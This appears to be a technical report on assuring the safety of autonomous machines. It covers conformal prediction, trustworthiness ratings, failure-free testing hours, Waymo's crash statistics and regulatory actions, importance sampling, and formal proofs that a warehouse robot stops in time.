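
### How many misses 99% coverage allows

At ten encounters an hour, a robot with a 1% error rate averages 0.1 misses an hour. If every miss were a dangerous failure, its failure rate would be 100,000 times the target.

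The company's detector missed only one recorded encounter in 100,000. Applying conformal prediction with a 1% setting would make the robot more dangerous, because the procedure selects the least cautious threshold that satisfies the setting. The detector would then miss nearly 1% of encounters.

A stricter setting needs far more data. The selected rank cannot be higher than the number of recorded scores, so n + 1 must be at least 1/α. To guarantee no more than one miss in 50 million, the company would need about 50 million recorded encounters. Its fleet has about 12 million encounters a year, so this would take more than four years. Somebody would also have to check every recording for people the detector had missed, and the company could not change the detector or the warehouses in the meantime.

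With the 1% setting, other safeguards have to catch nearly every miss. Hardware failures already take up 8 × 10⁻⁷ of the permitted 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, so only one miss in 500,000 could get through. A second camera running the same network would not be enough. Even if the two failed independently, they would both miss the person in one encounter in 10,000, and in practice dark overalls would be a problem for both. A laser scanner is more promising because it fails for different reasons. Separating people from robots would also help, but reducing encounters from ten an hour to one would reduce the misses only tenfold.

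Conformal prediction seems better suited to decisions where an occasional error does little harm, such as when to slow down early. For the final decision to stop, 99% is a very low standard.

### Guarantees under changed conditions

Taylor and colleagues tested what happens when the weather or light changes. They used conformal risk control, a related method that limits the average share of objects missed per image, and set the limit at 20%.

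| Test condition | How they set the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain, sand and snow | Separately for each condition | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| Fog | One threshold for all conditions | 25.1% | – |
| Night | On clear days | 28–36% | – |
| Night | Separately for night conditions | Within the 20% limit | 43–117 |

The guarantee failed when the calibration images came from other conditions, and recalibrating for each condition restored it. But at night, recalibration caused so many false alarms that a robot would hardly move. Recalibration also requires identifying the current condition, and the study's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog.

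Changing the confidence threshold could not have made the detector much better, because it missed 11–18% of the objects even at the lowest setting. The warehouse company would face the same problem if its detector missed ten of the 999 people entirely. The 990th score would then be 1, the required confidence would be zero, and the robot would have to stop all the time to keep the guarantee.

Researchers can also build in a margin for changes in the environment. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, simulated a vehicle that had to avoid two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. The vehicle predicted each obstacle's path and drew a region around the prediction, meant to contain the true path 90% of the time. The researchers then altered the obstacles' speeds and destinations in ten increasingly different environments. Regions based on the original data often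 failed to prevent collisions when the vehicle planned its whole route in advance. With enlarged regions, the vehicle met the 90% target in all ten environments and almost never collided.

The size of the extra margin depends on how much the conditions have changed. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know this without prior information, so they estimate it from data collected in the new conditions or similar ones. Another option is to prepare for the worst case. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested classifiers on changing mixtures of 26 kinds of data. Standard conformal prediction missed its target for some mixtures, while a worst-case version met it for all of them but was far more cautious than necessary.

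In the simulation, however, the vehicle had fewer collisions when it updated its plan at every step, even where the regions had become unreliable, because a wrong prediction matters less if the machine has time to correct it.

### Ratings that combine many properties

Calibration error and coverage mean little to most buyers, so several organisations are developing simpler ratings. IEEE's *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness* of AI systems, known as P8000.1, is still in development. According to IEEE, the working group approved a first draft on 22 April 2026. An assessor would give an AI system seven separate scores:

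- accountability for what the system does
- people's ability to supervise and overrule it
- robustness and safety
- privacy and the handling of data
- transparency about how it works
- fair treatment of different groups
- effects on society and the environment

IEEE intends the method to support a rating service and a certification programme. The list matches seven requirements from a European Commission expert group. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) describes these requirements as equally important. This could mean that each should have the same weight in an average, or that a system must not fail any of them. The second reading makes more sense for a machine that can injure people.

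P8000.1 grew out of a Joint Specification that the IEEE Standards Association (2024) published with French and German partners. The specification replaced a pass/fail result with grades. One of its sources, VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, gives a way to combine such grades. Assessors grade individual indicators from A to G, convert the grades to numbers from 0 (A) to 6 (G), and take a rounded average for each group of indicators, called a criterion. They then average the criterion results to get a grade for each broad value, such as reliability.

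For example, the criterion for robust design has eight indicators, including one on whether the system copes with changing environments. If a robot gets G for that indicator and A for the other seven, the average is 6/8 = 0.75. This rounds to 1, so the robot gets a B.

VDE partly remedies this by treating some indicators as necessary conditions. A G on any of these gives the whole criterion a G, but there is no such veto when criteria are averaged. Reliability has two criteria, design and operation. If a veto gives the robot a G for design and it has an A for operation, the average is 3 and its reliability grade is D. A buyer would see a mediocre grade, although the robot had completely failed a condition that VDE considers necessary.

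According to the ADR Association's copy of the specification, the description does not depend on a product's risk and sets no minimum requirements, though companies, users or governments may add their own. MISSION KI, a German initiative that used the Joint Specification, developed a quality standard that VDE (2025) describes as meant for low-risk AI systems. These ratings seem better suited to such systems than to a robot's person detector.

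*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) proposes an assessment for autonomous machines. It groups qualities from a review of more than 60 papers and standards under eight headings, including reliability, robustness, security and ethics. People with an interest in the system first decide which qualities matter for its use and how risky a failure would be. Assessors then choose standards and metrics, gather evidence and compare the results with the minimum requirements. If a system falls short on a quality, its developers must improve it and have it assessed again.

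The results appear on a chart with one axis per quality and a line marking the minimum for each. In an invented example, a swarm of robots performs its task well but doesn't meet the minimum for idle time, which suggests the swarm is too large. Chance and colleagues suggest a rating of one to three stars for the general public. A system with one star has passed a single type of assessment and is suitable only for low-risk uses. Three stars require evidence from at least two different types of assessment and full compliance with the relevant guidelines. The stars therefore mainly reflect the variety of the evidence, and two robots with three stars may have different failure rates.

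### How an average hides a dangerous robot

Suppose an assessor scores two warehouse robots from 0 to 100 on the seven IEEE principles. Robot A gets 20 on robustness and safety and 95 on the rest. Robot B gets 80 on all seven. The scores are invented, and the rules below are possible ways to combine them, not IEEE's.

| Rule | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 84 | 80 |
| 40% for safety, 10% for each of the others | 65 | 80 |
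| Lowest score | 20 | 80 |
| At least 70 for safety, then equal weights | Rejected | 80 |

With equal weights, the dangerous robot ranks first because its good scores for privacy and transparency offset its poor safety score, even though neither quality protects workers from injury. If the pass mark were 70, Robot A would fail only if safety had more than a third of the total weight. Even then, its makers could try to reach the pass mark by improving its documentation.

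Taking the lowest score prevents this, but it treats every principle as equally critical. A robot with excellent safety and a poor environmental score would get the same result as Robot A. A minimum for safety alone is more precise, and buyers can still compare the robots that meet it on their other qualities. But someone has to choose the minimum, and a robot just below it may be almost as safe as one just above it.

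The choice of scale can hide a danger even before anyone combines the scores. The company's detector finds people in 99.999% of encounters. If an assessor used that percentage as the detector's score, it would pass almost any reasonable-looking minimum, even though the robot fails far more often than its target allows. The minimum therefore has to use the same units as the requirement, such as dangerous failures per hour.

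Reporting the scores separately avoids the problems of combining them, but it leaves the buyer to decide how much safety is enough. A useful report on the warehouse robot would give the rate of dangerous failures next to the target rate, with the test conditions and the uncertainty, and list the other six scores below.

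## Estimating how often the system causes harm

The hypothetical warehouse company can find out how often its robots fail dangerously only by running them and counting the failures. If dangerous failures are as rare as one per million hours, most of the evidence will be hours without one. Statisticians can calculate how many failure-free hours are needed to support a claimed failure rate. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven far enough to make this kind of argument about serious injuries, but not yet about deaths.

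### How long the robots must run

Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then

P(no failures) = e^(−λT).

The company wants to rule out rates of 10⁻⁶ or more. It can do so with 95% confidence if a robot that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives

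T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁶ = 3.0 million hours.

The fleet runs for 1.2 million hours a year, so the test takes 2.5 years. If one failure occurs, the company has to use the probability of seeing at most one, which is e^(−λT)(1 + λT) and falls to 5% when λT is about 4.7.

| Dangerous failures seen | Hours needed | Years for the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 4.0 |
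| 2 | 6.3 million | 5.2 |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 8.8 |

The company should decide in advance how many failures it will allow. If it extends the test after every failure until the results meet the passing threshold, a bad robot has more than a 5% chance of passing.

A robot that only just meets the target will probably fail the test. If the true failure rate were half the target, the fleet would have a 22% chance of completing 3.0 million hours without a failure. At a tenth of the target, the chance would be 74%.

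Testing reveals a very unsafe robot much sooner. The company's detector misses one encounter in 100,000, so if nothing else stopped the robots, the fleet would fail dangerously about 120 times a year, or once every three days. The company would know within weeks that it was far from its target. The long test makes sense only after the company has added a safeguard like the laser scanner.

The company can also count only the failures that someone notices and reports. When a robot drives at a worker who jumps aside, there may be no injury and no report. The company could count only serious injuries, but its limit for those is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing that it meets this limit would take 30 million operating hours, which the company would need 25 years to accumulate.

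### Rates too low to test

A lower target rate requires more hours. Aviation uses a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures, for which the same formula gives 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log that many.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that neither testing a program nor extrapolating from its improving record can establish such low failure rates. Running several independently written versions of the program does not solve this, because nobody can test whether the versions fail independently at those rates.

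Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They accepted that combining tests with other evidence would support stronger claims, but not claims strong enough for the most critical software. Their rule of thumb is that if a system has run for t hours without failing and you know nothing else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing.

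Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. According to Zhao, Salako and colleagues' summary of the RAND work in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that their death rate is 20% lower would take about 5 billion miles. A hundred cars driving at 25 mph around the clock would need 12.5 years for the first claim and more than 220 years for the second.

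### What prior evidence buys

These calculations leave out everything engineers knew before the test, which Bayesian methods include. An assessor starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, called a prior, and updates it as results come in. However, few people can justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on which prior they chose.

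With conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is no higher than ε". Many distributions fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim. If the claim is that the failure probability per mile is at most p, and the car has driven n miles without a failure, the assessor can have at least this much confidence in it:

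θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where θ is the confidence they started with. The formula assumes that a car that misses the claimed limit misses it by a hair, because such a car is the hardest to tell from a good one.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's example, with ε set to a hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car met this goal would need 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. One who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

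For the warehouse robot, the same starting beliefs give about 0.76 million hours (seven or eight months for the fleet) and 5.2 million hours (more than four years). The method gives the same figure as the classical one, 3.0 million hours, when the assessor starts about 50% confident.

The reduction in testing comes entirely from the assessor's initial confidence, so the evidence for that confidence deserves as much scrutiny as the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means, and from the record of similar systems verified in the same way. The laser scanner might justify 90% confidence, but the neural network could not, because the company has already measured its reliability and found it far too low.

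Starting out confident can also increase the amount of driving needed after fatal crashes. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had killed 43 people, roughly the number expected in 5 billion miles at a rate 20% below the human one. A standard Bayesian calculation with a flat prior required 6.4 billion miles to show that the car's true rate was no higher than this. The conservative method required 79 billion, even for an assessor who had started out 90% confident.

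### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
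| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo calculates 95% intervals with an exact Poisson method, which for three crashes in 271.3 million miles gives a range of about 0.002 to 0.03 crashes per million miles. Even the top of that range is far below the benchmark, so luck can't plausibly explain the gap. Any serious doubt has to be about whether the comparison is fair.

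Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and official estimates of distance driven. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Because crash rates differ a lot between neighbourhoods, analysts give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The rate per driver is the one to compare with a driverless car's.

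Many human crashes never reach the police, but operators of driverless cars must report even minor ones to NHTSA. To account for this, Waymo raises the benchmark for reported injuries, assuming that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury benchmark has no such adjustment. Waymo's own count of serious injuries may be slightly low, since it depends on police reports and the company marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. But even if there were actually six serious-injury crashes, the rate would be only about a tenth of the benchmark.

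The benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so comparing Waymo's cars with it cannot show that they match the competent and careful driver described in the UN rules. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a crash involving an empty taxi puts fewer people at risk of injury. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed crash reports from all US operators for 2021 to 2024 and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones. Excluding empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so occupancy explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in airbag crashes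 is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This makes the airbag figure perhaps the most trustworthy of the three.

### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, dealt with unreported crashes differently. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes met or might meet this standard.

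Waymo had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate per mile was 68% lower.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo's crash rate as 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate of about four crashes per million miles, that distance would produce roughly two crashes, so one more or one fewer would change the rate by about half.

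The San Francisco figure is harder to dismiss. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, compared with 35% in the IIHS study. Some of the difference must come from the outcome, since IIHS counted crashes without injuries, and Waymo's data also run 18 months longer. The benchmark may matter too, because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urbanised area and did not give more weight to the dense streets where the taxis work. If those streets are more dangerous for everyone, the IIHS comparison would make Waymo look worse than it is.

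The two analyses found similar reductions in injuries across all cities, 81% and 82%. However, IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles. It could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish enough mileage data, so the results are evidence only about Waymo.

### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports through December 2024. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Such a crash counts as involving Waymo even though its car was standing still.

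Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, and includes them in the category of serious injuries. RAND's figures support this. Even if nobody had died, 271.3 million miles would be slightly short of the 275 million needed. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million. (These figures use the national death rate, which includes freeways and country roads, so the right benchmark for city taxis would be somewhat different.)

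The serious-injury record is some evidence that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths, because many crashes that injure people badly could have killed them. But it does not show that the cars cause 95% fewer deaths. A system could be very good at avoiding ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people, and the data are too sparse to rule this out.

### What the average missed

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* that three cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".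 It had already restricted them after similar incidents in May, but the cars kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's corrective measures. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

None of this contradicts Waymo's statistics. The human benchmarks exclude freeways, so the 95% reduction in serious injuries was not evidence about freeway driving, let alone about closed lanes. Waymo had extended its operational design domain beyond the conditions its best evidence covered.

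The other case happened on the kind of streets the benchmarks do cover. In a December 2025 recall, Waymo updated its software so that its cars would stay stopped for school buses with flashing red lights. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more.

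A crash rate barely reflects this sort of behaviour. Suppose, hypothetically, that one illegal pass in a thousand injures a child. The 25 violations recorded in Austin and Atlanta would then cause an average of 0.025 injuries, which would not show up in a count of hundreds of injury crashes. Yet the cars were repeatedly failing at something any competent driver knows how to do, and they were putting children at risk. Regulators were right to act before someone was hurt, and they could do so only because people had recorded violations as well as crashes.

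The warehouse company could make the same mistake. If its robots sometimes ignored the tape around a spill, it might see no injuries for years because workers rarely stand inside the taped area. It should count rule violations separately from injuries and divide them by the number of times the rule applied. Seven illegal passes of school buses would be alarming in ten encounters but not in a million.

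### Whether old miles still count

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven with many versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the mileage. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and requires tests to use the same software version that the reliability claim covers. It says relying on tests of earlier versions is probably infeasible for learned components, because engineers can't explain how the new network differs from the old one.

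Waymo gives several reasons for combining miles from different software releases. The fleet has grown so fast that most of the miles are recent. Researchers who study automatic emergency braking also combine data from different versions, and even different manufacturers. Splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each comparison. The company also evaluates every new release separately before it goes on the road.

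These replies work for the question Waymo says it is answering, which is whether its service has reduced crashes so far. They don't establish that the version now on the road is safe. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can improve over time even if not every update is an improvement, and a bad update won't show up in the trend until the next failure. For similar reasons, they object to judging safety by how often human test drivers take over. Some takeovers are unnecessary, and drivers may become less watchful as the system improves.

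The problem is smaller for a large fleet, though. If a new version drove 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, those miles alone would show with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes was below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week, so this would take weeks. A version as safe as the fleet has been so far would have about an 85% chance of driving that far without such a crash. However, the public would be exposed to the new version in the meantime, and the method doesn't help with deaths, because each version would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles.

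Smaller fleets have to reuse evidence from earlier versions if they can. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to this case by including the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version had driven the required 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who was certain that the new version was no worse would need no further miles. With 99% confidence, the new version would have to drive about 19 million miles, and with 80%, about 170 million.

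The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed because the assessor had strong prior evidence about the old version but was only 80% confident that the new one is as good. By the same method, the warehouse fleet would need about two more months after an update if the assessor were 99% confident that the new version is as good. At 80%, it would need about 19 months, so a company that updates its detector every quarter would never finish.

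The environment can also change while the software stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and has to be assessed for spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of its driving in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, and on this basis they assume 90% confidence that the new conditions are no worse. A thousand scenarios without a failure in the colder months then replace about 120 in the warmer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

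The warehouse company's best option is probably to limit what an update can change. If the laser scanner and brakes enforce the stop, and their software stays the same, the company can retrain its detector without discarding all its evidence about the stopping function. Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar for cars, but treat it as an approximation because a new network may create different emergencies for the safety system to handle.

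### Simulating rare events

Companies can also create rare situations on purpose instead of waiting for them. Importance sampling, one of the accelerated methods that Salako and Muhammad list, makes dangerous scenarios more common in a test and then corrects for this in the calculation. Each simulated failure gets a weight:

weight = (how common the scenario is in reality) / (how common it is in the test).

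In an invented example, workers are kneeling in one encounter in 1,000, and the detector misses 1% of them but almost nobody else. In 20,000 ordinary encounters, the company would expect 0.2 misses. If it simulates 20,000 encounters and makes half the workers kneel, it should see about 100. Each miss has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated miss rate is

100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁵,

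the same one in 100,000 as before. To see 100 misses in real warehouses, the company would have needed 10 million encounters.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumptions behind the weights. If workers kneel in one encounter in 200, the true miss rate is five times the estimate, and simulating more encounters does not correct the error. The simulated workers must also be as hard to detect as real ones. And engineers can make a scenario more common in the simulation only if they have thought of it.

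Engineers also use simulation to estimate what would have happened without an intervention. When a test driver takes over or a monitor brakes, nobody learns whether the machine would have crashed. Engineers can replay the recorded scene without the intervention, but they have to assume how other road users would have reacted. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) includes collisions simulated in this way alongside real ones. Its 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. Detecting differences in severe collisions requires many more miles because they are much rarer.

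Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is the most direct evidence Waymo offers about deaths, but it comes entirely from crashes that humans had, so it leaves out any crashes that the software would cause and a human driver would not.

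### When the records leave things out

Real operating data can also mislead if the records are too coarse. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not in which way, and even a conservative analysis of such logs can give a result that is much too optimistic.

The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs, but after a single failure it can change the answer greatly. In one example, an assessor who knew which type of failure had occurred needed about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, around a thousand times as many as an assessor who didn't know.

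In another example, no amount of further success was enough. The assessor had evidence only about the total number of errors, so a sceptic could suppose that a good monitor's only errors are false alarms. On that view, one missed danger proves that the monitor isn't good. The assessor couldn't have seen this from a log that recorded only "one failure". Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible mix of failure types and using the worst result. It would be simpler for the warehouse company to record whether each error was a missed person or a needless stop.

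They also tested the assumption that failures occur independently. If the assessor has any doubt about it, the worst-case confidence rises at first as failure-free results accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. This makes sense because a very long run of successes may mean only that conditions stayed easy. If the warehouse robots ran most of their 3.0 million hours at night in empty aisles, the formula would still give 95% confidence, but the company would have learned little about how the robots behave around people.

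Crash reports have gaps too, partly because the operators write them. Jang used a language model to classify the written descriptions and compared the results with other fields on the same forms. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other party, but the model's classifications of the descriptions matched in only seven. Where the form named a police agency, the model classed 47% of crashes as too minor to report, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police.

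## Proving properties of planning and control software

The invented warehouse company would have to operate its robots for 3.0 million hours without a failure to support its claim, and a new braking controller could force it to start again. A proof about the controller requires no driving and covers combinations of speed and distance that no robot in the fleet has encountered. But engineers have to state exactly what the controller must do and describe the robot and its surroundings mathematically, and the proof applies only where that description is accurate.

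Engineers write the specification, model the machine and its surroundings, state their assumptions and carry out the proof. Then they check that the code and the real world match the model. The methods below suit ordinary planning and control software (neural networks need different ones).

### Writing the specification and the model

A first attempt at a specification might be "the robot never collides with anyone". Nobody can prove this, because a person can walk into a robot that is standing still. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, define four properties that engineers can prove:

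- **Static safety:** the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.
- **Passive safety:** the robot is never moving when it touches an obstacle, even a moving one.
- **Passive friendly safety:** the robot also leaves moving obstacles enough room to stop.
- **Passive orientation safety:** the robot is responsible only for obstacles it can see, and must be able to stop within the area it can see.

A robot that never moves is passively safe, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a robot following their rules can still reach its destination and get through intersections.

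Some specifications concern the order of events, and engineers often write these in temporal logic. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car that must slow down for a pedestrian on the road until the pedestrian reaches the pavement. A similar rule for the warehouse robot would be

G(person → (brake U clear)),

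where G means "always" and U means "until". This looks right, but in standard temporal logic "until" also requires the path to become clear eventually. A robot that waited indefinitely beside an injured worker would violate the rule. A proof can't reveal that the engineers asked for the wrong thing.

The model has to be a hybrid system, which combines software that makes decisions at intervals with continuous physical movement. Engineers don't need to predict exactly what a person will do. Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles move in any direction at any speed up to a fixed maximum, so a single proof covers people who hesitate, turn round or walk straight at the robot.

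### A proof that the robot stops in time

The warehouse robot takes 1.0 s and 1.2 m to stop from 2 m/s, including its reaction time. A gap of 1.2 m is enough if the person stands still, but someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.6 m in that second, so the robot must start to react when they are still 2.8 m apart.

This calculation covers one encounter, but the proof has to cover every moment of every trip. It relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true whatever happens in the model. If d is the distance to the person, v the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration and V the person's maximum speed, the invariant is

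v = 0 or d > v²/(2b) + Vv/b.

In other words, either the robot has stopped or it has room to stop while the person keeps walking towards it. At 2 m/s, it needs 2.08 m: 0.8 m to brake and 1.28 m for the distance the person walks in that time. The controller makes a new decision at least every 0.2 s, so it may let the robot drive only if the person is more than 2.8 m away. Otherwise the robot must brake or, if it has already stopped, stay still.

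The proof has four steps:

1. The robot starts at rest, so the invariant is true at the beginning.
2. Suppose the controller lets the robot drive. The person is then more than 2.8 m away. In the next 0.2 s the robot covers at most 0.4 m and the person at most 0.32 m, which leaves more than 2.08 m. This is enough at full speed, and a slower robot needs less.
3. Suppose instead that the robot brakes for t seconds. The gap shrinks by at most vt − bt²/2 + Vt. The robot's speed falls to v − bt, and putting this into the invariant shows that the distance it needs shrinks by exactly vt − bt²/2 + Vt as well. If the gap was large enough before, it still is.
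4. The invariant is therefore always true. While the robot is moving, the distance it needs is greater than zero, so the gap is too. The robot cannot be moving when it touches the person.

Mitsch and colleagues proved a more general version using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Their robot can drive along curves and accelerate at up to A, and it needs a distance of

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)),

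where ε is the longest time between decisions. For the warehouse robot at its top speed, where A is zero, this gives 0.8 + 1.28 + 0.72 = 2.8 m. If the robot could still accelerate at 1 m/s² from that speed, it would need about 3.1 m. Because KeYmaera treats these quantities as symbols, the theorem holds for all permitted values, and the company would not need a new proof for a robot with better brakes.

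At 2.8 m, the robot stops just as the person reaches it. If a distracted walker needs another metre to notice the robot and stop, passive friendly safety would require 3.8 m.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof for the warehouse robot depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The robot never exceeds 2 m/s | A ramp, or a faulty speed sensor |
| It brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more | Oil, worn brakes, a heavy load |
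| A new decision takes effect at least every 0.2 s | An overloaded computer |
| People approach at no more than 1.6 m/s | Someone running or riding a scooter |
| The detector reports everyone in the path by the time they are 2.8 m away | A missed detection, or someone stepping out from behind a shelf |
| The measured distance is never too long | A badly adjusted camera, or a load that sticks out in front |
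| The robot starts at rest | A restart while the robot is rolling |

Suppose that oil on the floor reduces braking to 1.5 m/s². The robot then takes about 1.5 s and 1.7 m to stop, and the person covers about 2.5 m in that time, so the distance needed becomes about 4.2 m. A robot that starts to react at 2.8 m will still be moving at about 1 m/s when it reaches the person. The theorem is still true, because it covers only robots that brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, but it no longer guarantees that this robot will stop in time. The robot would also need about 4.2 m on a clean floor if the person were jogging towards it at 3 m/s.

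The company could make its robots react at 4.2 m everywhere, and the same proof would work. But the robots would then stop for people much farther away, and in a busy aisle they might hardly move.

The least realistic assumption is that the detector reports every person. Its misses alone make the robot's failure rate a hundred times the target, and the proof does not lower that rate.

Engineers can prove that the code matches the model. Mitsch and colleagues studied an obstacle-avoidance algorithm and report that another team used the theorem prover Isabelle to show that a C program implemented it correctly. That team had analysed the robot's physical movement only on paper, so the two teams' proofs complement each other.

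Whether the model matches the world is a question for measurement. The company would have to load a robot fully and test its brakes on the worst floor it can find. (A runtime monitor can also watch for broken assumptions during operation.)

Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe a comparison between simulated and real tests of an automated car. Their software simulated the car meeting a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing, and found several dozen safety violations in more than 1,000 tests. The researchers then repeated selected cases on a test track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. The results broadly agreed, and the car hit the dummy once, but the car's path often differed significantly from the simulated one. A proof about the simulated path would not have covered those differences.

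### Four ways to check a model

| Method | What it produces | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Confirmation that no state of the model breaks the rule, or a sequence of steps that does | The number of states multiplies with every component |
| Theorem proving | A machine-checked proof, often for unlimited ranges of values | Somebody has to find the proof, and a failed attempt may not show whether the claim is false |
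| Reachability analysis | A region that contains every state the machine could reach | The calculation gets harder with more variables, and the region grows with uncertainty |
| Probabilistic model checking | The probability of a failure in the model | The number of states again, and the need for realistic probabilities |

A model checker explores every state that the model can reach. If the robot's software has ten modules with ten states each, there may be 10 billion combinations, and an eleventh module would multiply them by ten. When the tool finds a violation, engineers can follow the steps that led to it. For example, it might find that a new route cancels the order to brake if it arrives just after the detector reports a person. Testers could easily miss such a coincidence. However, speed and distance can take infinitely many values, so engineers usually have to simplify them before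 using this method.

Theorem provers can handle continuous quantities directly, as in the stopping proof. Mehdipour and colleagues note that a theorem can also cover an unlimited number of vehicles. But most theorem provers need human help, so a car typically can't use them to check its plans as it drives.

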